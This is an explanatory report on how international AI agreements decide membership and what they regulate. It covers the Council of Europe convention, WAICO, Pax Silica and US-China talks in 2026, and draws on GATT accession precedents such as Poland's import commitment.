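# International AI agreements among states with different governance models: who may join and what is regulated

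## Background: different ways of governing AI and the two questions a treaty must answer

In an international agreement on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), governments accept common rules for building or using the most capable AI systems. The drafters must decide who may join and on what terms, and what the rules apply to. What the rules apply to is called the treaty's regulated object, and it may be a system, an activity such as training a model, an amount of computing, a piece of hardware or a kind of actor.

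The choice of what to regulate and the choice of who may join affect each other. If a treaty regulated the manufacture of the most advanced chips, its drafters would have to address whether Taiwan could join, because it is the most important of the few places that can make them and most governments do not recognise it as a state. A treaty on AI-written propaganda would not have this problem. If a treaty instead restricted the release of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, much of the burden would fall on China, which promotes such models abroad as a public good. In July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot released an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes as the largest yet. A limit on open weights might be good policy and still keep China from joining.

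The choice of members also affects what a treaty can regulate. Drafters who insist on including both the United States and China must find something both will agree to regulate, and may end up with terms so vague that they forbid nothing. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reports that the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two governments to attempt little more than defining basic terms, such as "frontier model", in their first AI talks under the current Trump administration.

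The members' governance models add to the difficulty. A governance model is the way a state steers its AI industry, whether by ownership and direction, by licensing and regulation, or mainly through markets and courts. A duty to close state laboratories requires nothing of a country that has none. A country whose courts answer to the ruling party would find it hard to carry out a duty to let companies challenge the regulator in independent courts.

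### How a state becomes bound

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets out most of the rules. A government usually signs first, which shows that it intends to join and obliges it in the meantime not to defeat the treaty's purpose. It then ratifies the treaty, which means formally accepting it after obtaining whatever approval its own constitution requires. A state that did not sign can join in one step, called accession. Once the treaty is in force for a state, that state is a party.

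A state can sign a treaty and leave it unratified indefinitely. The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 and has never ratified it, although it treats much of the text as customary law. To ratify a treaty, an American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won 56 of the Senate's 100 seats in the November 2026 elections, so an AI treaty supported by every Democrat would still need eleven Republican votes if all 100 senators were present. Presidents often bypass the Senate by making an executive agreement, which binds the country under international law just as a treaty does. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties and is unlikely to refuse. The European Union can join treaties in its own name, but on many subjects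 each of its member states must ratify as well.

A treaty's text also sets when it takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 names 44 states that must all ratify it first. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. Naming the indispensable states protects the others from being bound without them, but it gives each named state a veto.

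A state can sometimes join a treaty without accepting all of it by making a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of a particular provision for that state. Some treaties forbid reservations, and the Vienna Convention rules out any that are incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. In an AI treaty, reservations would most likely concern national security. For example, a government might accept a cap on training runs but exempt its defence ministry's computers.

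Annexes and protocols let a treaty change over time. An annex is a technical part that the parties can often amend by a simpler procedure than the main text requires, so it suits lists and numbers that will need updating. A protocol is a further treaty attached to an earlier one, and a state may join the earlier treaty without joining the protocol. The United States ratified the UN climate convention in 1992 but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set the emission targets. The word is also used in "protocol of accession", a negotiated document that sets the special terms on which one state joins an existing agreement.

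Declarations and dialogues are not legally binding. A text is binding if the governments meant it to create legal obligations, whatever its title. A declaration states a shared position, and a government that departs from it damages its reputation. A dialogue is a promise to talk, like the US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that Berkowitz (2026) reported in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

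### The United States, China and the European Union in late 2026

The United States comes closest to the market model, and it has no general federal statute on AI. Most of the new law comes from the individual states, which enacted 131 AI bills in 2025, according to an industry group cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The federal government has spent a year trying to limit state regulation. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the main federal attempts to override those laws has had the force of a statute. A bill now in the House, the FRONTIER Act, would cover only developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations (single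 arithmetic steps), and one of its two sponsors is rewriting it so that stricter state laws stay in force.

The White House has mostly relied on promises from the leading AI developers. At the end of September 2026, President Donald Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that on 3 December the six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Because the accord is between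 a government and its own companies, it creates no duties towards other states.

The events of June 2026 fit the market model badly. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic, a private developer in San Francisco, to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company announced the same day that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. This was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

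Accounts of the reason differ. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, and thought the finding was too narrow to justify a recall. The Washington Examiner connected the government's pressure with a hacking incident linked to China. Anthropic said the letter contained no details.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after eighteen days. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models, and that the department kept the power to reimpose the restrictions. OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, apparently without an order. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had by contrast resisted requests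 to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove (2026) cites in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. An American developer can therefore refuse a request from Washington, but it complies within hours when the request becomes a legal order.

In China the state sets the direction much more openly. "AI Plus", a State Council plan of August 2025, sets targets for AI adoption across the economy by 2027 and 2030. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion must first pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The rules do not cover systems that a developer keeps for research or internal use.

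Many of the firms that build China's leading models are private. Moonshot is a startup, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba is listed in New York and Hong Kong. A government that controls licences, finance and access to computing can still steer private firms, but a treaty clause on "state-owned developers" would miss many of the country's leading AI companies.

The European Union relies on regulating AI in advance. Its AI Act of 2024 bans some uses, sets conditions for others that it classes as high-risk, and requires extra testing and incident reporting for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act applies to anyone who places a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The Union also uses voluntary methods. It offers model developers a code of practice as a way to show that they comply, which Meta declined to sign. European governments also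 fund computing centres, and they kept military and national security uses out of the Act. The American order of June affected European customers too, and Sobhan found some European lawmakers calling it a "kill switch".

These systems differ in what they regulate as well as in how strictly they regulate it. The Chinese rules cover services offered to the public, the European rules cover products on a market, and the American order of June covered access by foreigners. The FRONTIER Act would impose duties on developers that train above a certain scale. It could therefore cover a powerful model that a company trains and uses only in-house, even if the other three did not. Treaty drafters cannot simply copy what to regulate from the members' existing laws, because those laws do not all regulate the same thing.

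### Why "state-controlled" and "market-based" make poor treaty categories

Evidence from the summer of 2026 counts against writing a treaty with one set of duties for state-controlled AI sectors and another for market-based ones. Within a few weeks, the United States set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release, imposed a compulsory order on one company, and then replaced the order with negotiated conditions. A classification based on how a government treats its developers would have had to change with each step. One based on ownership would be more stable, but it would put Moonshot and Anthropic in the same class, which few people would find useful.

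Someone would also have to decide which label each state gets. If one label brings heavier inspection, every government will argue for the other, and each will have facts to support its case. China could point to its private startups, and the United States could point to its voluntary accord.

The distinction still reflects a difference in how openly companies and regional governments can oppose the national government. Anthropic published its disagreement with the order on the day it arrived, and American states pass AI laws that the White House opposes. A Chinese company or province would find either much harder. This affects how much outsiders can learn about a breach from companies, courts or the press, and so how much inspection a treaty needs. But the difference is one of degree, and it varies from one government power to another within the same country. A more answerable question for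 a treaty is whether each member's government can make every developer on its territory obey a given rule and show the other parties that it has done so.

### The Shenzhen statements and the missing treaty

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, gave opposing views of what governments should do about AI at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Trump said that AI was almost completely good but had "bad elements" that needed careful management. He then rejected regulation, but reports of his wording differ. *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (IANS, 2026), which draws on White House pool reports, has "robust" instead of "globalist". The difference matters for a treaty because opposition to "globalist" rules leaves room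 for national law and perhaps for a bargain between two governments, while opposition to "robust" rules would exclude strict rules from any source.

Xi, meeting Trump the same day, called on the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The contrast is narrower than it looks, because Xi asked for communication and coordination rather than a binding limit, and in a speech to the summit he called AI an engine of growth and urged its wider use.

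The meeting produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, although the Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later told CNBC that both presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how this would work or be monitored. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control in general but no limits on military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The understanding is at most a shared political position, and the two sides describe it differently. Trump expects to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, according to the Russian newspaper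 AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

As of early December 2026, no binding global agreement limits frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Governments have set up narrower arrangements. One is the Council of Europe's framework convention, which GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) describes as the first binding international treaty on AI. The others are the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and the US-led supply-chain initiative Pax Silica, which Zweifel-Keegan sees as rivals.

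## Who may join the AI agreements that already exist

Governments have so far taken three approaches to admission. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states, opened its AI convention to countries it believes share its values. China opened WAICO to every state. The United States invites its chosen partners to join Pax Silica. None of these arrangements binds a state yet, because the convention and the WAICO agreement are not in force and Pax Silica is based on a political declaration.

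### Shared values

Article 30 of the Council of Europe's convention allows the Council's member states, the non-member states that helped draft the text, and the European Union to sign. The Council names eleven non-members that took part, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Argentina. Counting the Holy See as a state, 57 states and the Union may therefore sign. Membership in the Council or participation in the drafting was used in place of a test of values, and nobody examined how any of these governments treats AI.

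Membership in the Council of Europe is a rough substitute for a test of how a state is governed. Russia was still a member when preparatory work on the AI convention began in 2019, and it could sign today if the Council had not expelled it in March 2022 for invading Ukraine. Azerbaijan may still sign, although the Council's parliamentary assembly refused to seat its delegation in January 2024, partly because of the country's human rights record.

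Every other state needs an invitation. The convention's preamble refers to extending cooperation to other states that share the same values (Council of Europe, 2024), and Article 31 sets out the procedure. Once the convention is in force, the Committee of Ministers, where each member of the Council has a seat, may invite a state after consulting the parties and obtaining the consent of all of them. The invitation also needs two-thirds of the votes cast, a majority of the whole committee, and the vote of every party that sits on it. China would therefore need the agreement of each existing party, and San Marino, which has signed, could block it alone after ratifying.

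The Dutch government's treaty database page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories to the convention by late October 2026. Fifteen are members of the Council of Europe. The others are the European Union, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. None of the Union's 27 member states has signed in its own name. Of the 19 Council members outside the Union, all but Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have signed.

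Only the European Union has ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026. The Council of Europe's page lists the Union under "Parties", although the convention is not yet in force for anyone. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council member states. The Union is not a member state, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states. Those three will most likely come from the fifteen Council members that have signed, since the Union's members have left the matter to the Union. If four governments ratified together in mid-December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027, after a waiting period.

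The parties will then have to ensure that people affected by an AI system can get enough information to challenge its decisions and can complain to an authority. They must keep assessing a system's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law as it changes, and their authorities must be able to ban or suspend particular uses. A conference of the parties' representatives will review how well they do this. National defence falls outside the convention, and parties need not apply it to national security.

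The convention changes rather little for the European Union, the only signatory that has ratified it. In a declaration attached to its ratification, the EU said it would apply the convention's principles to private companies through its AI Act, which it had adopted before signing the convention.

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which fourteen countries and the European Union founded in 2020 for joint research and policy advice, had a less demanding test of values. An applicant had to endorse the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, and the existing members then decided whether to admit it. The partnership operates under terms of reference instead of a treaty, and its council approved a revised version, *Terms of Reference* (2022), in Tokyo. Members work on joint projects but owe each other no legal duties.

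Governments can easily endorse principles. In June 2019 the G20 leaders, including those of China and Russia, welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's own. China could have cited this if it had applied to join the Global Partnership on AI, but its admission would have depended much more on the members' decision than on the principles. The requirement to endorse principles also did not divide countries into separate camps. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* reported that Brazil and Serbia, which belong to the partnership, were also among the founders of WAICO.

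### Open to every state

UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued for open admission at the Shanghai conference where China launched WAICO in July 2026. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he told the delegates, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). On this view, a technology that will affect everyone should not be left to a few countries or companies.

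Article 10 of the WAICO agreement opens membership to all states and sets no criteria, according to an article-by-article account by the international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras. Applicants still need the approval of the Council, WAICO's decision-making body. Without criteria, a bad human rights record does not formally bar a government from joining, but an applicant that the members dislike cannot argue that it meets the requirements for membership. Because only states can join, Taiwan has little prospect of membership.

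Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Twelve of the countries are Asian and ten are African. The other seven include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela. None of the 29 belongs to the G7 or the European Union. Eight more countries (Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica) signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By mid-August, 38 countries had signed.

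These countries are so far only signatories, though news reports usually call them members. The Chinese foreign ministry's notice of the July ceremony, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), records signatures by the eight later arrivals, so they too would still have to ratify. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European standards office in Beijing, instead describes those eight as having acceded.

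The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first of the 38 to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*. The legislature's decision is a single sentence approving the agreement as signed in Shanghai, and Beijing Daily printed it as *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026).

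The number of votes needed to carry a decision in WAICO's Council depends a good deal on how many signatories become members. Two-thirds of all members must attend a plenary session of the Council. It decides by consensus, but if every effort at consensus fails, two-thirds of the members "present and voting" can carry a decision. With 29 members, the quorum is 20, and if all 20 vote, a decision needs 14 votes. Magliveras gives the figure as 13, but 13 out of 20 is only 65%, which is less than two-thirds.

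Under the UN General Assembly's rules, "present and voting" covers only members who vote for or against, so abstentions lower the number of votes needed. If WAICO reads the phrase the same way and ten of the 20 members present abstain, seven votes are enough. If it counts abstainers as voting, 14 are still needed. The table uses the General Assembly's reading.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends and all vote | Votes needed if half of that quorum abstains | Votes needed if every member votes |
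|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 7 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 9 | 26 |

WAICO can begin work with three members, and Magliveras warns that a single favourable vote could then carry a decision. This is right only if two members attend and one abstains; if both vote, they have to agree. The more practical worry is that the first few members will adopt the financial regulations, and presumably the rules of procedure. A government that takes two years to ratify may find that China and two other members have already written them.

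According to Magliveras, China has no veto in WAICO. If all 38 signatories joined and voted, it would take 13 of them to block a proposal. China's influence is more likely to come from having designed the organisation, hosting it and offering much of the technology and training that members want. Magliveras calls WAICO a project that one state has devised and, so far, carried out.

Members of WAICO will have to pay an annual contribution, on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's classes, and give a year's notice if they want to leave. In return they can expect help from the organisation, which the agreement tasks with matching AI suppliers with users, training people, encouraging open-source development and coordinating national rules and technical standards, all in the civilian field. 海口网's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), a report from Chinese state television, adds an assurance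 that joining will not affect a country's cooperation with third parties or bring "unnecessary" constraints on its AI development. This assurance is clearly meant for governments that do not want any constraints, though the word "unnecessary" leaves some room for them later.

In July 2025, a commentary from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) described an earlier, more demanding design for WAICO, in which countries would enter tiers of membership in phases and be rewarded for committing to shared standards. It also mentioned voting rights for companies and praised WAICO for setting no ideological preconditions. Magliveras finds no membership criteria in the agreement that governments signed a year later, and mentions companies only as possible donors, whose money the Council must approve. If the tiers were a serious proposal, the negotiators gave up a way to link a member's status to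 its commitments.

The agreement probably does not define AI. Magliveras mentions no definition, and the state television report lists purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership among the contents, but not definitions. WAICO does not need a definition as long as it only offers training and trade, because no rule then limits which systems members may build. Keeping to civilian AI may be harder, since the same general-purpose model can write software for a hospital or an army.

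Magliveras thinks WAICO might one day issue legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty. But he cites no article that would make the Council's decisions binding on members who voted against them. If the Council lacks that power, a government that disliked a guideline could probably ignore it.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is even more open, because every UN member can attend without applying. Of the bodies compared here, it is the only one that includes both the United States and China. The General Assembly created the dialogue in August 2025, together with a scientific panel of 40 experts. Pan (2025) reported in *联合国大会通过决议设立全球人工智能治理新机制* that the Danish delegate, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the new bodies, and that the Iraqi delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, called for a fair and inclusive framework. The dialogue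 first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet in New York in 2027. Governments discuss policy and receive the panel's annual report, but attending does not bind them to any duties. Magliveras observes that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

### By invitation

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Its signatories promise to cooperate on secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to computing, but the declaration is not a treaty. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. That June, 35 countries signed a separate text, the State Department's AI Opportunity Statement.

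The United States has chosen these partners for their chips, capital and raw materials more than for their form of government. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where state investment funds pay for much of the AI industry, joined in January 2026. Taiwan, which WAICO's rule would probably exclude, contributed to the launch meeting as a guest. Because of this flexibility, countries left out cannot tell what they would have to do to join.

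American officials have also considered discouraging their partners from joining other bodies. The State Department drafted a letter advising the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement against "duplicative initiatives" and telling them that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The Next Web had little doubt that WAICO was the target. But the draft was undated and named neither China nor WAICO, and the department had not sent it when the outlet reported on it in August. The outlet's headline, which said that Washington "tells countries to choose", therefore overstated what the department had done.

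If the State Department did send such a letter and act on it, it would add a loyalty condition to a group that has no written conditions. China, by contrast, has promised that WAICO's members may work with whomever they like. Many governments would rather not choose. The Next Web notes that the memberships of WAICO and Pax Silica overlap. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's convention on the day it opened, 5 September 2024, and the WAICO agreement less than two years later. Governments may want both American chips and Chinese models. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months, according to The Next Web, citing figures from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Governments can easily belong to several bodies as long as none of them demands much, and a rule against it would be hardest on middle-sized countries that buy from both sides.

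### Whether open admission means light duties

AI bodies generally impose only light duties, whether they admit everyone or choose their members. WAICO and the UN dialogue admit everyone and require little of their members. The Global Partnership, Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Statement choose their members, and none of them imposes a binding duty to restrain AI either. The Council of Europe's convention is the exception, and its duties are not yet in force.

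One exception among six bodies is weak evidence that selecting members makes strict duties possible. Outside AI, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 shows that a treaty with open admission can also impose strict duties. Any state may join without a vote on its character, and 193 have done so. To join, a state must agree to destroy any chemical weapons it has and let international inspectors in. WAICO also admits states without a test, but its members take on almost no demanding duties.

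China more likely kept WAICO's duties light because it wanted many members quickly. That aim would also explain the lack of admission criteria, so neither feature need have caused the other. The approach seems to have worked, since WAICO had 38 signatures within about a month, while the Council of Europe's convention took more than a year and a half to reach 21. But signatures are a poor measure of how much governments are willing to take on, because ratification has been slow for both agreements. The convention has one ratification so far, and WAICO had one by early November.

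WAICO's approach also follows from a principle that China has defended elsewhere. In a July 2026 position paper, which The Next Web quotes, the Chinese government asked states to respect each other's "digital sovereignty" and wrote that each may choose its own path of technological development. Judging applicants on their domestic AI policy before admitting them would be hard to reconcile with that principle, as would a strong inspectorate, though China has accepted one for chemical weapons.

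### The case for and against testing values

The best reason for a value test is that it can make governments' promises more credible. Other states can trust a promise more if breaking it has consequences for the government at home. Independent judges can impose such consequences by ordering a ministry to comply, so foreign governments need not rely only on sanctions. Some of the duties in the Council of Europe's convention make little sense without such judges. For example, a right to challenge an AI system's decision does little for people if the authority that hears the complaint takes orders from the ministry responsible for the decision.

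Choosing like-minded founders also protects the text during drafting. States that share the aim can agree on demanding terms that later arrivals must accept to join, whereas an open negotiation lets every reluctant government try to weaken the draft. Some European critics see WAICO as an example of what they want to avoid. A contributor to *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, a collection from CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, argues that China built WAICO to make an alternative to rights-based AI governance seem normal, and calls Serbia's membership a wake-up call for Europe. But the collection also describes China's bid for leadership as still more aspiration than influence.

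So far the convention gives this case little support. Governments have to pass the value test only once, when they sign. The United States passed and signed on the first day, under President Joe Biden, but it has not ratified, and Trump's remarks in Shenzhen make it unlikely that he will ask the Senate to approve a treaty of this kind. American courts, though independent, cannot hold a government to a treaty that it never ratified. Georgia also passed, but less than three months after signing, its government suspended talks on joining the European Union and police broke up the protests that followed.

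The main argument against value tests is that they keep out the states whose AI matters most, above all China. China has the strongest developers of advanced AI outside the United States, and under Article 31 it could join the convention only if every party agreed. Excluding China may also keep out the United States, the other country a treaty on advanced AI most needs. If a treaty limited the training of frontier models and left China out, American officials would have good reason to refuse it, since their companies would be holding back while Chinese ones went on.

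Open admission has not brought the two together in a treaty either. WAICO would consider an American application, but the United States has shown no wish to apply. Magliveras suggests that Western states, and the European Union in particular, will stay away because they already have binding rules of their own. This is unconvincing, because the Union already had its AI Act when it joined the Council of Europe's convention. Distrust of an organisation that China designed and hosts seems a better explanation, and a more generous admission clause could not have removed that distrust.

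The effect of excluding a country from a treaty depends on what the treaty regulates. A Norwegian who wants to challenge an automated decision about a welfare payment benefits from the Council of Europe's AI convention whether or not China joins. But a cap on the size of training runs would do little to protect that person if one of the two leading AI countries were outside it. Admitting countries based on their values can therefore suit a human rights treaty but be wrong for a treaty on frontier AI. A frontier AI treaty depends on whether its members can make their developers comply, and free elections or Council of Europe membership don't show whether a government can do that.

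The existing agreements have no good way of admitting governments that could meet most of an AI treaty's obligations but not all of them. WAICO has few obligations that an applicant could ask to adjust, and the Council of Europe's convention allows only one reservation, for federal states. Article 31 of the convention lets the Committee of Ministers decide whether to invite a country but provides no procedure for negotiating the terms of entry.

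## Entry on negotiated terms: how planned economies joined the GATT

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which governed much of world trade from 1948 until the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over in 1995, had a procedure for negotiating the terms of entry. Twenty-three governments negotiated the treaty in 1947, mainly to lower their tariffs, or taxes on imports. Each member listed its maximum tariffs in a schedule attached to the treaty. Members also owed each other "most-favoured-nation" treatment, so a tariff cut that one member offered to any country had to apply to every member.

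Between 1966 and 1973, GATT members admitted four communist-ruled states: Yugoslavia, Poland, Romania and Hungary. Poland and Romania had planned economies, in which the state sets output, prices and foreign trade. Yugoslavia and Hungary had partly moved towards markets.

### Why a tariff cut meant little in a planned economy

A tariff cut works by changing what importers choose to buy. Suppose a foreign pump costs 100 dollars and a local one costs 115. A 20 per cent tariff raises the price of the foreign pump to 120 dollars, so buyers choose the local one. If the government cuts the tariff to 10 per cent, the foreign pump costs 110 dollars and many buyers will switch to it.

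In a planned economy, officials decided how much to import. If the plan called for 500 foreign pumps, the country bought 500, whether the tariff was 20 per cent or zero. A tariff only moved money from a state trading company to the state treasury. Cokic (2026), in *When the East goes West*, notes that quotas governed these countries' trade, which made a compulsory tariff cut virtually meaningless.

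Other trade rules had the same weakness. A government could promise to treat Danish and Canadian suppliers equally while its purchasing officials favoured one of them without publishing any rule. Members could normally act against "dumping", which means selling goods abroad for less than at home, but comparing the two prices proves very little if the state sets the home price.

If GATT members had exchanged tariff cuts with a planned economy, they would have opened their own markets and received almost nothing in return, so they needed to ask for something else.

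### "On terms to be agreed"

Article XXXIII of the GATT let a government join "on terms to be agreed" with the existing members, and did not mention market economies. *Article XXXIII*, a chapter of the WTO's guide to GATT law, explains that the original 1947 text required every member's consent and that a 1948 amendment reduced this to two-thirds. The Council of Europe's AI convention, by contrast, requires the consent of every party.

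GATT members had no general policy on planned economies, according to GAO's *International Trade*, a 1990 fact sheet from the audit office of the US Congress. They dealt with each applicant separately. "Market economy" was a contested category, one that members needed to discuss but could not agree to define. Article XXXIII let them admit a country without defining the term. They could ask how the applicant decided what to import, then seek a commitment that would affect those decisions.

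A working party of members examined each application and could draft a protocol of accession. In later practice, the applicant described its trade system in a memorandum and answered written questions, while interested members negotiated tariffs with it. The members then voted, and the protocol took effect thirty days after the applicant accepted it.

Market economies also joined the GATT on special terms. Switzerland joined in 1966 with a reservation that let it keep import restrictions under some of its own laws. Its protocol also contained a reservation on currency rules, and Poland, Romania and Hungary later received identical ones. Almost every country that joined after 1949 had to apply much of the GATT only as far as its existing laws allowed.

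Article XXXIII also offers a way to include Taiwan, whose chip factories an AI treaty might need to cover. It allowed a government to join on behalf of a "separate customs territory" that controlled its own trade, so members did not have to decide whether the territory was a state. In 1992, GATT members set up a working party on Taiwan's application under the name "Chinese Taipei" and, to meet Beijing's concerns, agreed to adopt China's accession protocol before Taiwan's. Taiwan joined the WTO in January 2002, a few weeks after China. An AI treaty could similarly admit any authority that controls chip production on its territory, though China would probably have to accept the arrangement again.

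### Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia

Czechoslovakia was a founding member and never negotiated a protocol. Its government signed the GATT's founding act in October 1947, less than four months before the communist coup of February 1948. The other members made no special adjustment when the country became a planned economy, and experts consulted by GAO thought it traded too little to justify one. In 1951 the members allowed the United States and Czechoslovakia to suspend their obligations to each other, but Czechoslovakia stayed in the GATT. When Poland began to explore membership in 1957, the Czechoslovak delegates reportedly worried that a debate about Poland would draw attention to their own country's position.

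The same problem could arise in an AI treaty. A government might nationalise its leading developer after joining, or start giving orders to companies it had left alone. The terms it agreed to when it joined might then no longer fit, so the treaty should let members reopen them.

Yugoslavia changed its economy before it became a full member of the GATT. It was a communist state outside the Soviet bloc, and workers' councils had considerable control over many of its firms. It became an observer in 1950, an associate member in 1959 and a full member in 1966. As an associate it introduced a tariff and gave up its multiple exchange rates. A state can use such rates to restrict imports whatever the tariff is, by charging more dinars per dollar for some goods than for others. Cokic cites the economist Rudolf Bićanić, who wrote that the prospect of joining the GATT was the main reason for abolishing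 the multiple rates in 1961.

By 1966, tariffs had a real effect on what Yugoslavia imported, so GATT members accepted ordinary tariff concessions from it and asked for no import target or special review. Yugoslavia did agree to continue liberalising its trade. GAO concludes that Yugoslavia joined, in effect, as a market economy, although nobody had to declare it one.

### Poland's promise to import more

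Poland was the first country to join the GATT with a state monopoly on foreign trade and no working tariff. It applied for full membership in March 1959, but the members offered only a form of association. Polish trade officials had considered introducing a tariff, which would have required changes to the country's system of fixed prices. A GATT official suggested that Poland could instead promise to import more as its "entrance fee". According to GAO, the idea of import commitments came from the charter of the International Trade Organization, which was never established.

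In the final terms of its accession, Poland undertook to increase the total value of its imports from GATT members by at least 7 per cent a year (*Protocol inzake de toetreding van Polen tot de Algemene Overeenkomst*, 1967, printed in English in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad). This single commitment took the place of the long list of tariffs that another country's schedule would contain.

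Poland's promise to import more suited its planned economy. A tariff cut would not have changed what state companies bought, but a minister could order them to buy more abroad. The other members could also check the result without relying on Polish statistics, because their own customs offices recorded what they sold to Poland.

Each year Poland had to consult the members about its import targets for the following year, and they reviewed trade over the past twelve months. If imports had fallen short, the members could make recommendations, unless the reason was an unexpected drop in Polish exports to them. Poland needed this exception because it had to earn Western currency from exports to pay for its imports.

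The promise had a weakness, because it was about value and made no allowance for inflation. Suppose Poland imports goods worth 100 million dollars in one year and 107 million in the next. It has kept its promise. But if prices have risen by 10 per cent, the change in the quantity of goods is

1.07 ÷ 1.10 − 1 ≈ −0.027,

which is a fall of about 2.7 per cent. After five such years Poland would be spending 40 per cent more and receiving about 13 per cent fewer goods. With inflation of 2 per cent, by contrast, the same promise would require real growth of 4.9 per cent a year. How much Poland had to do therefore depended on inflation, which nobody in 1967 could predict and which rose sharply in the 1970s. The annual targets could be set in quantities as well as values, so the reviewers had a way to correct for this, but the 7 per cent promise covered only value.

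The protocol also left unclear what Poland had to do after a bad year. If imports fell from 100 to 80, Poland might have to increase them by 7 per cent from the new level, to 85.6 the next year, or it might have to return to the original path and reach 114.5. An AI treaty with a yearly target would need to state the unit of measurement and the starting point more carefully.

From 1971, Poland could ask to renegotiate the promise. If the talks failed, it could change the promise anyway, and the other members could then withdraw something equivalent.

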